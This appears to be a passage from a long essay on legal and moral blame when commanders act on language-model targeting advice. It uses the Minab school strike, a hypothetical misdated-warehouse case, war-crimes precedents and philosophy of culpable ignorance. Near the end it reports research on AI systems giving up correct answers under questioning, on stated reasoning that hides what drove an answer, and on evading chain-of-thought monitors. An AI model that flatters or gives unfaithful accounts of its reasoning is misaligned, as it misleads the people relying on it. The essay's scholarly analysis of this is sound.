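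The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The US Defense Department declined to comment on the mission's report, according to the Los Angeles Times. In the same report, the mission accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), so it would be hard to argue that the mission took Tehran's side.

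Two parts of the finding are open to challenge. An indiscriminate attack is, roughly, one that the attacker does not or cannot direct at a specific military target, but the mission also found that the Americans aimed at this building, apparently believing it was military. A defence lawyer would argue that this was a failure of precautions, which breaks the law of war but is not necessarily a crime. The Rome Statute also does not list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime, so an ICC prosecutor would have to charge something else.

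The mission attributes awareness of the risk to "the US", but a criminal court would have to find that awareness in a particular person. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note knew that something had changed, but did not approve the strike. The officer who approved it may never have seen the note. Combining their knowledge would not establish mens rea for either of them. If the reported database warnings concerned Minab and reached someone with authority over the target, they could establish that person's awareness.

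### An unpublished investigation

Cohen's sources told him that, within a week of the strike, the first two stages of a routine damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. Analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence in a third stage, but by early July nobody had ordered it. The sources said Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews with those involved, so only a handful of officers could see it.

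A US official gave Cohen a more innocent explanation. According to the official, the Pentagon had opened an independent investigation to replace the third stage. Its findings reached Central Command in April, and the delay since then was due to further inquiry into failures going back years. This is plausible, but it leaves the findings with the command that carried out the strike, and other commanders could have used them during the war. *UN demands justice after Iran school strike*, in The Standard, reports that the UN human rights chief had asked for the investigation to finish soon and for its findings to be public. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress made a similar demand in July.

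In October, people familiar with the matter said that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that officials had described the inquiry as all but complete for months, while the Pentagon said publicly that it was still going on. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but that period would not begin while the investigation remained officially open.

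By December 2026 there was no public sign that the Pentagon had released the report or disciplined anyone, though a service can discipline its members without announcing it.

In November, Iran's vice-president for legal affairs said the country had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to a Press TV report relayed by Sputnik. Claims against the US government would probably fail. American law bars most suits over combat or harm abroad, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity from civil claims in Italian courts over crimes by German wartime forces. Iran also said it was considering going to the International Criminal Court. Iran is not a member, but it could accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, which could also expose its own officials to prosecution.

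### The case under each view

Those who hold the commander fully responsible can argue that Minab is an old kind of mistake, in which a map was wrong and someone ordered an attack without checking it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was Project Maven's first director, makes this argument in The Decoder, saying a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But even if he is right, an approving officer who honestly believed the map entry probably has a defence to a war crimes charge. The disciplinary process is supposed to cover carelessness, but it has so far produced no public result.

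An officer approving targets could not have changed the unlinked note, the staff cuts or the order for speed, which gives some support to the view that commanders take the blame without real control. But people higher up made at least two of those choices, so the evidence points more to misplaced or unshared blame than to a gap in responsibility. Minab has not yet produced a moral crumple zone either. Elish expects the nearest operator to take the blame soon after a notorious accident, but critics of the strike first accused the AI, and officials then blamed a mix of databases, budgets and habits. The unpublished report could still single out a junior officer.

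Advocates of wider liability can point to the most people who might be held liable: those who left the databases unconnected, those who cut the reviewers and those who set the pace. Yet nothing public shows that any of them knew about the school, and criminal law rarely punishes people for making someone else's mistake more likely. State responsibility fits these facts better, since almost everyone involved worked for the US government, but it would be hard to enforce. When Iran sued over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, it relied partly on a friendship treaty that the United States has since ended.

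It is not yet clear which view the Minab strike supports, because that depends on facts that only the investigation is likely to contain. If an officer overrode a warning about this site, the case for his personal guilt becomes strong and the complaint about lack of control becomes weak. If Maven displayed the entry as current and gave him no way to see its age, the reverse is true. If a programme manager knew that users were relying on a check the software did not perform, and said nothing, there would be good reason to consider the responsibility of people other than the commander. Even a full report might reveal little about language models, since the known failures lie in a database and in what people expected of Maven.

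## What a reasonable commander must check before acting on machine advice

The UN mission faulted the United States for failing to do everything feasible to verify the Minab target. Lawyers generally judge such a failure by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. Judges and governments developed this "reasonable commander" standard from a few trials and the rules on attacks in Additional Protocol I, long before commanders could consult language models.

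### Rendulic and the bar on hindsight

In late 1944 General Lothar Rendulic led a German army out of Finland into northern Norway, expecting Soviet forces to pursue it. His men removed most of the population of Finnmark province and destroyed its houses, bridges and ports. The Soviet army did not follow nearly as far as he had expected.

An American tribunal at Nuremberg tried him with other generals in the Hostage case. In February 1948 it acquitted him over the destruction but convicted him on other charges. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), the judges accepted that in retrospect the danger "did not actually exist". But they held that they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time", and that an honest error of judgement was no crime.

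This rule exists because a commander cannot know the outcome before he acts, and a court that judged him by the outcome would be punishing bad luck. The rule should also apply when the outcome is good. A commander who approves a strike without looking at the evidence has been careless, even if the strike happens to hit a real depot.

Rendulic may not have deserved the benefit of the rule. The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023) is Nobuo Hayashi's summary of work by a team of historians, lawyers and ethicists. They found that Rendulic had thought some destruction necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region. The Nazi commissioner for Norway suggested that, and Hitler ordered it. The prosecutors did not ask Rendulic why he had not varied the destruction according to the threat in each place, and the judges largely took his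 account at face value. A commander who approved 40 machine-drafted nominations could just as easily claim afterwards that he had weighed each one, and a court would need evidence to test the claim.

The judges also applied a lenient standard. According to the War Crimes Commission's text, they asked whether Rendulic could "honestly" have concluded that the destruction was necessary. Hayashi's team finds that the law now requires a mistaken decision to be objectively reasonable as well as honest.

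### Galić and the duty to verify

The Yugoslav tribunal stated this objective test of proportionality in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. The court asks whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties (quoted in Trabucco and Larsen, *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, 2025). A commander who sincerely expected four deaths fails this test if a competent officer with the same information would have expected forty.

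The reasonable commander test applies a rule in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I that bans attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The expected harm and the anticipated advantage are both forecasts, so the outcome cannot determine whether the attack was lawful.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and must not launch an attack that they expect to be disproportionate. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Many states understand "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations.

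In the warehouse case, verification matters more than proportionality. If the building is only a shelter, striking it brings no military advantage that could justify the estimated four deaths. The commander may have weighed the harm carefully, but against the value of destroying a depot that did not exist.

When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders must base their decisions on their assessment of the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". If a reasonable officer would have asked for a recent photograph, the photograph counts as available even if nobody fetched it. The 2019 note about the Minab school is a harder case, because it was available to the United States but perhaps not, in practice, to the officer who approved the strike.

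### How a mistake of fact excuses

An attack based on a mistake does not break the law of war if the commander took all feasible precautions and the mistake was reasonable. If the mistake was honest but careless, the attack may have breached Article 57, though the commander may still have a defence to a war crimes charge.

Trabucco and Larsen argue that an Israeli commander could not escape culpability for civilian deaths by blaming a recommendation from the Gospel, since officers at several levels authorise each target. They are right that the recommendation itself is no defence. But if it led the commander to believe honestly that the target was military, that belief may well be a defence.

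Hayashi wants the International Criminal Court to narrow this defence by accepting only reasonable mistakes. This would exclude wilful blindness, or deliberately avoiding the truth, and discourage reckless use of faulty information. It would suit cases involving machine advice, where a commander could avoid learning inconvenient facts by leaving a report unopened. But Article 32 of the Rome Statute does not mention reasonableness, and the legal scholar Piątkowski points out that the Statute's final text does not include wilful blindness. Judges who added the requirement would come close to making carelessness a war crime, which the states that drafted the Statute mostly avoided.

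For now, the reasonable commander standard is mainly a test of whether the attack was lawful and whether the commander did his job. It affects his criminal guilt only indirectly.

### What the commander must know about the model

Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard. They also argue that a commander must disregard a system whose output is consistently wrong or unreliable, even if his superiors have ordered him to use it. In their view, he should stop using it as soon as reasonable doubt about its reliability arises.

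This last rule seems too blunt. Every source of intelligence is sometimes wrong, and a model that misdates reports may still be good at translating intercepted messages. The commander needs to know how reliable the model is for the task in front of him, and an overall accuracy score is very little evidence of whether it gets dates right.

Suppose tests show that the model gets one date in fifty wrong, and that each of the 40 estimates cites three reports, so the list contains 120 dates. If the errors are independent, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one date is wrong, and on average two or three will be. Most of these errors will be harmless, but the commander cannot tell from the drafts which are harmful.

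An officer can check for this fault by opening each report only to compare its date with the draft, which might take 20 seconds per report, or 40 minutes for all 120. A commander who knows what the model gets wrong can order this check within his hour. If he had heard only that "AI makes mistakes", he would need a full check, for which he has no time. Because Article 57 requires him to do everything feasible, knowing about the fault increases what the law expects of him.

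A commander doesn't have to test the model himself, and can normally rely on the test results his service gives him. But those results may be out of date if the supplier has since updated the model, or irrelevant if the testers used tidy English reports and his staff feed it translated intercepts. If nobody has tested the model on the kind of work his staff use it for, he should treat its draft as unverified, however well it reads. These checks don't settle whether he deserves less moral blame because he could not inspect the model's reasoning.

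### Opening the reports and relying on the staff

The judges who acquitted Rendulic were much stricter about reports. They held that commanding generals in occupied territory could not plead ignorance of reports their subordinates had sent them. A general also had to ask for further reports where "inadequacy appears on their face". Field Marshal Wilhelm List had received reports of the unlawful killing of thousands of people in reprisals, and the judges held him responsible for failing to stop it.

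A commander must read the estimate and ask for more if it has an obvious defect. The principle behind this duty comes from cases about a general's responsibility for crimes in his territory, not checks on a target, and the reports in those cases had gone to the generals themselves. A document that a model cites in a footnote reaches the commander less directly, but the principle still applies fairly well.

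Even without an obvious defect, the commander sometimes has to check the reports behind the estimate, or have someone else do so. He has the most reason to do this when the whole nomination depends on one report, when many people would die if it were wrong, or when he knows that the model has trouble with this kind of source. The time available also matters. Planners who picked a target long in advance can rarely claim that opening three reports was not feasible, while an officer with two minutes to stop a missile launch can claim this much more easily.

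A commander may usually rely on his staff to read the reports for him, since no headquarters could work otherwise, and the criminal law has been lenient about such reliance. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. A committee reviewing the bombing campaign for the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor advised against pursuing the senior leaders over the embassy bombing, because another agency had given them the wrong information. But it also wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence.

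A language model removes one of the usual grounds for trusting the staff. When a captain writes an estimate himself, his citations are some evidence that he has read the reports, but an estimate written by a model can cite reports that nobody in the headquarters has opened. The commander therefore needs to find out separately whether anyone has read them, by asking or by requiring the responsible officer to sign a statement that he has. He should also notice when the answer cannot be true. If two officers send up 40 estimates an hour, each citing three reports, they cannot have read all 120 reports carefully in that time.

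### Whether the tools displace judgement

Commanders have to check the facts a model gives them, but Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, raises the deeper worry that AI decision-support systems change how commanders judge. Proportionality requires them to weigh civilian lives against a military gain, which have no common unit. Dorsey argues that armed forces have increasingly turned this judgement into arithmetic, and that AI speeds up the process.

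Dorsey's main example is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a limit on expected civilian deaths that the United States and some allies have used. If the estimated number of deaths is below the limit, a commander can approve the strike without asking a higher headquarters. Dorsey fears that commanders come to treat such numbers as the answer to whether a strike is legal. Software may also anchor their judgement, so that they adjust only slightly from the first estimate they see, even when new information contradicts it. She adds that commanders who keep following recommendations may lose the skill to make the assessment themselves.

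In the warehouse case, the limit is five deaths, so an estimate of four keeps the decision at the commander's level. That figure may make the strike look routine to him before he has thought about who the four people are.

A cutoff determines who must approve a strike, however, and does not make the strike lawful. Commanders also need numbers, because they cannot weigh civilian harm without some idea of its size. Dorsey's case rests on argument and general research into bias, not on tests of commanders making these decisions. She is concerned that numbers will displace judgement, but a language model's prose can displace it too. If the model drafts a paragraph concluding that the expected harm "is not excessive", it has written the part of the estimate that the commander was supposed to think through.

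Dorsey draws on the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock, who argues that these systems reshape legal reasoning. Woodcock thinks software is unfit to advise whether an attack is proportionate, because it works from patterns in past data, while the commander has to judge this attack in its own context. A system that only supplies information raises a subtler problem, because it selects the facts the commander reasons from. If a model turns "possible depot" into "depot", the commander may apply the law correctly to the wrong facts.

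Anna Rosalie Greipl gives a different example in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). Software that looks for threats by analysing how people walk may mark a disabled civilian as dangerous because its training data included few people who move as he does. This result does not classify him as a combatant, but an officer who already expected a threat may be less likely to question it. Greipl doubts that giving officers more time would be enough to prevent this, because the assumptions are already in the system when they start to use it.

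Better information can help commanders obey the law, and neither Dorsey nor Greipl denies this. Software doesn't get tired, and it can compare thousands of reports in the time an analyst needs for one. A tool that had linked the 2019 note to the Minab target could have prompted someone to look again. But Hayashi cautions that in Iraq and Afghanistan, plentiful and accurate intelligence did little to prevent basic mistakes caused by negligence, poor judgement and fatigue.

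The case for using a language model is strongest for tasks such as finding contradictions, checking dates or asking whether a building's use has changed, because an officer can confirm the answers and they give him more to consider. He has nothing to check the model's answer against when weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, so the case is weakest there. A headquarters could reasonably use a model to search for reasons not to strike but forbid it to draft the paragraph on proportionality.

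### The warehouse in three versions

Suppose the estimate dates an ammunition delivery to last week, but the report it cites is 14 months old. The commander approves the strike, and the building turns out to be a shelter.

**The date is visible in the citation.** The text gives the date as "last week", but the citation below it gives the correct, older date. A careful reader could notice the conflict even in 90 seconds, and a reasonable commander would stop and ask about it. He might still approve the strike if the other two reports were recent, independent of each other and clear about the ammunition. If he missed the conflict, he was careless and probably failed in his duty to verify the target, but he probably committed no war crime. If he noticed it and went ahead without asking, he is in much more serious trouble, because he knew the evidence might be stale.

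**Only the original report shows the older date.** The text and the citation both give last week's date, and nobody has warned the commander about the model. If his intelligence officer told him that someone had opened the reports, he was entitled to believe it, and his mistake was probably reasonable. If nobody had opened them and he didn't ask, whether his mistake was reasonable depends on whether the strike could wait. The target was a warehouse, so unless he had reason to think the ammunition was about to be moved, he could have postponed the decision until someone had read the three reports. The one-hour deadline counts in his favor only if there was a military reason for it.

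The result changes again if a clerk entered the wrong date in the original report. The commander could not then have found the mistake by reading the report, only by having someone look at the building again.

**The commander had been warned.** As in the buried version, the draft shows no sign of a problem, but a circular the week before warned commanders that the tool misdates sources, so the draft's appearance should not reassure him. Comparing three dates takes about a minute, and he has almost no excuse for skipping the check unless the strike was urgent. The warning makes a breach of Article 57 fairly easy to show, though it would not prove recklessness by itself.

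The duty to verify concerns what a commander does before a strike. A commander who orders a check of the dates used in a machine's recommendation acts reasonably, even if an officer wrongly confirms them and people die. Skipping the check is a failure of duty even if the correct date would have changed nothing, though that might matter for compensation.

### Rejecting the advice

A commander can also err by rejecting advice, but the legal consequences depend on the error. If the model recommends striking a real ammunition depot and he declines, he has almost certainly not broken the law of war, which limits attacks but does not require them. His superiors may still discipline him for doing his job badly, especially if the enemy later uses the ammunition against his troops.

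A commander's legal risk is much greater if he overrides a warning. Suppose the model's output includes a warning that a warehouse may contain families, and he strikes it anyway. Because he had that information, he needs a reason for discounting it. He would have one if a drone crew had watched the building all night and seen only soldiers. Irritation with a tool that raises too many alarms would not be enough, unless its alarms had proved worthless. A prosecutor may also be able to use the overridden warning to show that he was aware of the risk.

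A commander can also reject advice about how to attack, but not merely because it came from a machine. If the model suggests a smaller bomb, or a strike at night when a nearby market is closed, Article 57 requires him to consider such options where they are feasible. He may refuse them for a good military reason.

The rule against hindsight also protects a commander who rejects advice that later proves sound, because the outcome doesn't make his decision unreasonable. If the tool had been wrong about warehouses nine times out of ten, a sensible commander might well ignore it the one time it was right.

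Failing to use a tool at all is harder to judge. Meerveld and colleagues titled a 2023 article *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*. No general rule of the law of war obliges an army to buy such software. But the committee that reviewed the bombing of Yugoslavia wrote that a commander must direct his forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly, with some discretion over which means to use.

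Suppose the headquarters has a program that compares each date in an estimate with the original report. The check takes a minute, and testing has shown that it works. A commander who knows about the program and doesn't use it has probably not done everything feasible. If the program is untested, or raises more false alarms than his staff can follow up, he may reasonably do without it. Whether he has a duty to use a tool or to distrust it therefore depends on how well it has performed on this task.

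### When everyone relies on the same tools

If most commanders come to rely on language models, what counts as reasonable for a commander may change. Trabucco and Larsen expect people to demand more certainty as the technology improves. They see two risks in this. Some commanders may become overcautious and check the same target repeatedly, and others may trust the system too much. In ten years, a court might ask why a commander had not run a cross-check that is routine by then but that few headquarters have today.

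The standard could also fall. If every headquarters approves machine-drafted estimates without opening the reports, a commander on trial could call respected officers to testify that they would have done the same. The loss of skills that Dorsey worries about would make this worse, because the officers who set the benchmark would have forgotten how to make the assessment unaided. Greipl similarly fears that legal reasoning could drift towards speed and optimisation without anyone noticing.

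What a commander must check depends largely on who the reasonable commander is supposed to be. Hayashi reports that Valentin Jeutner, a contributor to the study of the Rendulic case, compares the test to the common law's reasonable person, who need not share the habits of a profession. Jeutner asks whether the reasonable commander should be a soldier at all, or should reflect the experience of everyone affected by war. Common practice could more easily lower a purely military standard.

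Under ordinary negligence law, following common practice does not always protect a defendant from liability. In 1928 two American tugs lost their coal barges in a gale after missing radio forecasts that would have warned them to seek shelter. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time, but in the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932) an appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device. The decision has no authority in the law of war, but its reasoning fits Article 57, which requires commanders to do everything "feasible", whether or not it is customary. On that reading, a commander would find it harder to justify leaving a good checking tool switched off if its use were common. A commander who had time to read the reports would not be excused because others commonly left them unread.

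## Blame for acting on reasoning that cannot be inspected

A commander can find out whether anyone on his staff has opened the reports behind an estimate, but not how the model weighed them. If the model weighed them wrongly, he may have done everything the law expects and still wonder whether he is to blame. Philosophers who study ignorance as an excuse have argued about similar cases for decades.

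Philosophers treat blame as a separate question from whether the act was wrong. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, calls the distinction crucial and gives the example of a kleptomaniac who steals a candy bar. She acts wrongly, but she may not be blameworthy. Similarly, bombing a shelter full of families can be a terrible wrong even if the commander who ordered it has an excuse.

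### The knowledge condition

On the usual view, a person deserves blame for an act only if he had enough control over it and knew enough about it. The second requirement, called the knowledge condition, is roughly that he knew, or should have known, that the act was wrong or risky.

In *Ignorance and Blame*, the philosopher Daniel Miller (2019) describes a man who poisons his guest by putting arsenic in the tea, thinking it is sugar. The man is blameless if someone secretly swapped his sugar for arsenic, but he is to blame if he keeps the two in unlabelled jars on the same shelf, although he is just as ignorant of what he is putting in the tea.

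The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of: what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. The commander in the warehouse case knows that killing sheltering families would be wrong, that he can decline the strike and that about four civilians will probably die. But he thinks he is destroying an ammunition depot, so he is mistaken about what he is doing. Most philosophers accept that such a factual mistake excuses a person unless he is to blame for it.

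### The argument from opacity

Someone defending the commander could argue as follows:

1. A person is blameworthy for an act only if he knew, or should have known, that it was wrong or risky.
2. He should have known this only if he could have found it out.
3. The commander could have found it out only by inspecting the model's reasoning.
4. He could not inspect the model's reasoning.
5. Therefore he is not blameworthy for the strike.

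The first premise is fairly safe. Some philosophers hold that ignorance is culpable whenever it comes from a lack of moral concern, a view that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) calls attributionism. But most of them still require a person to know the plain facts of what he is doing. The premise also excuses only people whose ignorance affected what they did. A commander who would have bombed the building even if he had known about the families can't use his ignorance as an excuse.

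The second premise is true only if "could have found it out" includes earlier opportunities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a pilot who starts to take off without releasing the gust lock, which holds a parked aircraft's control surfaces still. She doesn't know the lock is on, but she is to blame if that is her own fault, for instance because she skipped the checklist.

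The third premise is the weakest. A person can often check a conclusion without following the reasoning behind it. Opening the misdated report would have revealed the wrong date, and a drone might have shown children going in and out. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 81 Australian officer cadets watched film clips and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' choices, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes. A commander who reads a written estimate cannot see the target, but he can often ask for a view of it.

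The fourth premise is mostly true, because a model's explanation of its own answer can be unreliable.

The argument therefore fails in the warehouse case as described, but it works better in a narrower one. Suppose the model has read 3,000 intercepted messages and concluded that an ammunition courier uses the building. Nobody can reread them all before the strike, no drone is available, and the model has given too much weight to a few ambiguous phrases. Here the mistake lies in reasoning the commander can't check.

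### Knowing that one does not know

Even then, the commander knows that he hasn't seen the grounds for the conclusion. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, thinks that acting with this knowledge can be enough for blame. In his view, a person who knows that he doesn't know the answer to a question and goes ahead anyway is taking a chance, unlike someone who has never considered the question or has a false belief about it.

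How much a commander must investigate depends on what he is about to do. In Guerrero's example, Jack and Jill both want to know whether an abandoned house is empty. Jack is counting the town's residents, so he can knock, look inside and shout a few times. Jill is going to demolish the house, so she may have to check every room, perhaps twice. Similarly, a language model's estimate might be good enough for deciding where to send a drone but not where to drop a bomb.

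Guerrero's principle, "Don't Know, Don't Kill", does not condemn every strike in war, even though no commander ever knows everything about a target. It makes an exception for a person who believes that something of substantial moral significance compels him to act. Guerrero formulated the principle for killing creatures whose moral status is uncertain, such as pigs, but he says that his arguments, suitably modified, also apply to ignorance of ordinary facts. A commander who relies on an unread draft to stop a missile launch could then be blameless, but he would not have this excuse for striking a warehouse tonight if it would still be there tomorrow.

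### How far back blame can go

If the commander wasn't aware of any risk when he approved the strike, his critics have to trace the blame to an earlier choice, as people blame a drunk driver for deciding to drink. Holly Smith calls such a choice a "benighting act" because it leaves the person ignorant. Failing to ask who had read the reports could be one.

But the earlier choice also has to be blameworthy, and this leads to a regress, which Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have used to defend a lenient view. Suppose the commander didn't ask about the reports because he assumed that his staff read them. He assumed this because nobody had told him otherwise, and nobody had told him because he had missed a briefing. At each step he didn't know he was doing anything wrong, so he is to blame for that step only if an earlier one was his fault. On their view, he is to blame only if at some point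 in the chain he consciously did what he believed, all things considered, to be wrong.

Zimmerman thinks people rarely do wrong knowingly. Rosen emphasises how hard it is to tell whether someone has, since a person who starts to do wrong often talks himself into thinking it is fine. If they are right, most officers who approve strikes on bad advice either deserve no blame or can't be shown to deserve it.

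Most philosophers think this excuses too many people. William FitzPatrick's reply, *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008), traces culpable ignorance to vices such as laziness, overconfidence and incuriosity, even in someone who doesn't see them as vices. Neil Levy objects that such a person has no reason to change from his own point of view, so it isn't reasonable to expect him to.

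George Sher goes further and does not require awareness for blame. In one of his examples, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, a dispute there delays her for hours, and she forgets the dog. She bears it no ill will and never decided to take a risk, but Sher thinks she is to blame because she could and should have remembered.

These views give different results for a commander who read a circulated warning that the model misdates sources but forgot it on a busy night.

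| View | When ignorance is no excuse | The commander who forgot the circular |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman and Rosen | When it goes back to a conscious wrong | Probably excused |
| Guerrero | Also when he knows he is taking a serious chance | Probably blameworthy if he knew the reports were unread |
| FitzPatrick | When it comes from a vice such as laziness | Depends on why he forgot |
| Sher | When he should and could have known | Blameworthy, unless the pressure was overwhelming |

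Guerrero's view seems the most plausible for commanders. It doesn't require proof that the commander secretly thought he was doing wrong, and it doesn't make him blameworthy for every lapse of memory. Someone trained on a fallible tool has usually been told about the risk, so it is fair to assume he was aware of it unless evidence suggests otherwise.

Sher's view has the odd consequence that years of relying on machine advice can partly excuse an officer. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's staff college, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) that systems which hide how they reach their recommendations can erode a commander's practical judgement. If a commander has lost the ability to notice a suspicious estimate, he could not have known better on the night. Critics would have to blame him, or the service that trained him, for letting that ability decay.

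### Trusting experts one cannot follow

Commanders have long relied on reasoning they could not follow. A general untrained in chemistry can't check a chemist's analysis of a suspected nerve agent, but few people would call him reckless for accepting it.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layman can use to judge whether such trust is justified: the expert's arguments and how well he answers objections, whether other experts agree, what people who assess experts think of him, his interests and biases, and his track record. Goldman suggests that the track record may be the best of these. For example, a person who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens when predicted.

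A language model can have a track record too. If it has summarised 1,000 reports and officers have compared the summaries with the originals, the commander has good evidence of how accurate it is on that task. A record of correct target nominations is much harder to build, because investigators may never enter the building after a strike. Secondary explosions would suggest that a depot held ammunition, but their absence could mean either that the nomination was wrong or that the depot was empty.

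Goldman points out that agreement between advisers is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a building is equally likely to be a depot or not, and the model and a human analyst are each right nine times out of ten. If the model classifies the building as a depot, the chance that it is one is 90 per cent. If the analyst looks at separate evidence and agrees, the chance rises to nearly 99 per cent. But if he has only read the model's draft and repeats its conclusion, his signature on the estimate adds no evidence, and the chance stays at 90 per cent.

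A commander can be justified in trusting a model's conclusions on some tasks without understanding how it reached them, as long as he has evidence that they are usually right and checks them when the stakes are high. So the fact that a model's reasoning cannot be inspected is not by itself a reason to blame him for relying on it.

### Where the comparison with an expert fails

A commander can hold a human expert to an answer given the day before, but a model may change its answer when questioned. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that several AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user asked whether they were sure. Those systems are old now, but if a current model does the same, questioning it could replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

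A captain who writes "confirmed depot" also risks his reputation, and perhaps his career, if the building turns out to be a shelter, so he has a reason to write "possible" when he has doubts. A model faces no such risk. Its supplier may lose a contract if it performs badly, but that gives the supplier a reason to reduce errors in general and does not make the model's output about a particular building more cautious.

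The third difference is that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its conclusion. Researchers call stated reasoning "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. The proportions were lower on harder questions.

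Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computation inside a smaller model as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the one.

More encouragingly, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning is much more revealing when a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps. Suppliers have since replaced the models in all three studies, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

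The problem seen in the experiment with hints could also arise in a headquarters. An officer who types "draft the nomination for the depot on the east road" has already told the model what the building is. The draft may then cite three intelligence reports to support a conclusion that came mainly from the officer's wording. A commander who reads it would think the reports had led to the conclusion.

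People give false reasons as well. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality. So an expert's account of his own thinking isn't fully reliable either, though a commander who knows him well can allow for that.

The findings on faithfulness weaken one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, the arguments an expert gives, but not the track record or independent checks. A commander shouldn't accept a conclusion merely because the model explains it well. If he found the explanation convincing and checked nothing else, he may have overestimated how thoroughly he had checked the recommendation.

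### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Sometimes the commander will have done everything he should and people will still die. Many philosophers think he owes their families something even then. Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Onlookers would try to comfort him, but they would think badly of him if he felt no worse than they did. Williams used the term "agent-regret" for the particular regret the driver feels about what he did.

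In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to accept responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does, even if this agreement is the person's only connection to the harm. A commander could make the same agreement about a language model.

A commander probably cannot take on blame in this way, since an innocent man who confesses does not become guilty. But even if he is not at fault, he can explain what happened, apologise, press for compensation and change the procedure. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, cites a European Commission report that distinguishes having no one to blame from having no one to explain the harm publicly or pay for it.

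A general's statement that he takes full responsibility may end the inquiry before anyone learns whether he was at fault. In *Moral Responsibility, Technology, and Experiences of the Tragic*, Coeckelbergh (2010) argues against assigning full moral responsibility after engineering disasters such as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, because the people involved seldom have the control or knowledge that traditional theories require. A general's apology should therefore leave open who deserves blame.

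### Gaps worth accepting

Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral duties conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet, as when a doctor can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both. Whoever makes the choice may suffer lasting guilt, and others may punish them for resolving a conflict that had no right answer. Danaher thinks that handing some of these choices to a machine could reduce this guilt and punishment, provided people accept that nobody will then be fully responsible.

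Danaher claims this only for some choices, and his argument barely helps the warehouse commander. Mistaking a shelter for a depot is a factual error that better information would have prevented. Weighing four civilian lives against the destruction of a real depot is closer to a tragic choice, but an AI decision-support system leaves that choice with the commander, so he can't claim to have handed it over. If he did let the model decide, he would escape some of the guilt, but the people being bombed would lose a human decision, to which they have at least as strong a claim as he has to peace of mind.

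Danaher is more persuasive about the urge to find a culprit. If the model was well tested, the staff read the reports and the mistake was undetectable, it would be unfair to blame the commander just because people feel somebody ought to be blamed.

### The strike and the workflow

The warehouse commander made two decisions that deserve separate judgement. Weeks before the strike, he agreed that the model would draft estimates and that he would approve or reject 40 of them an hour. On the night itself, he approved the estimate for the strike.

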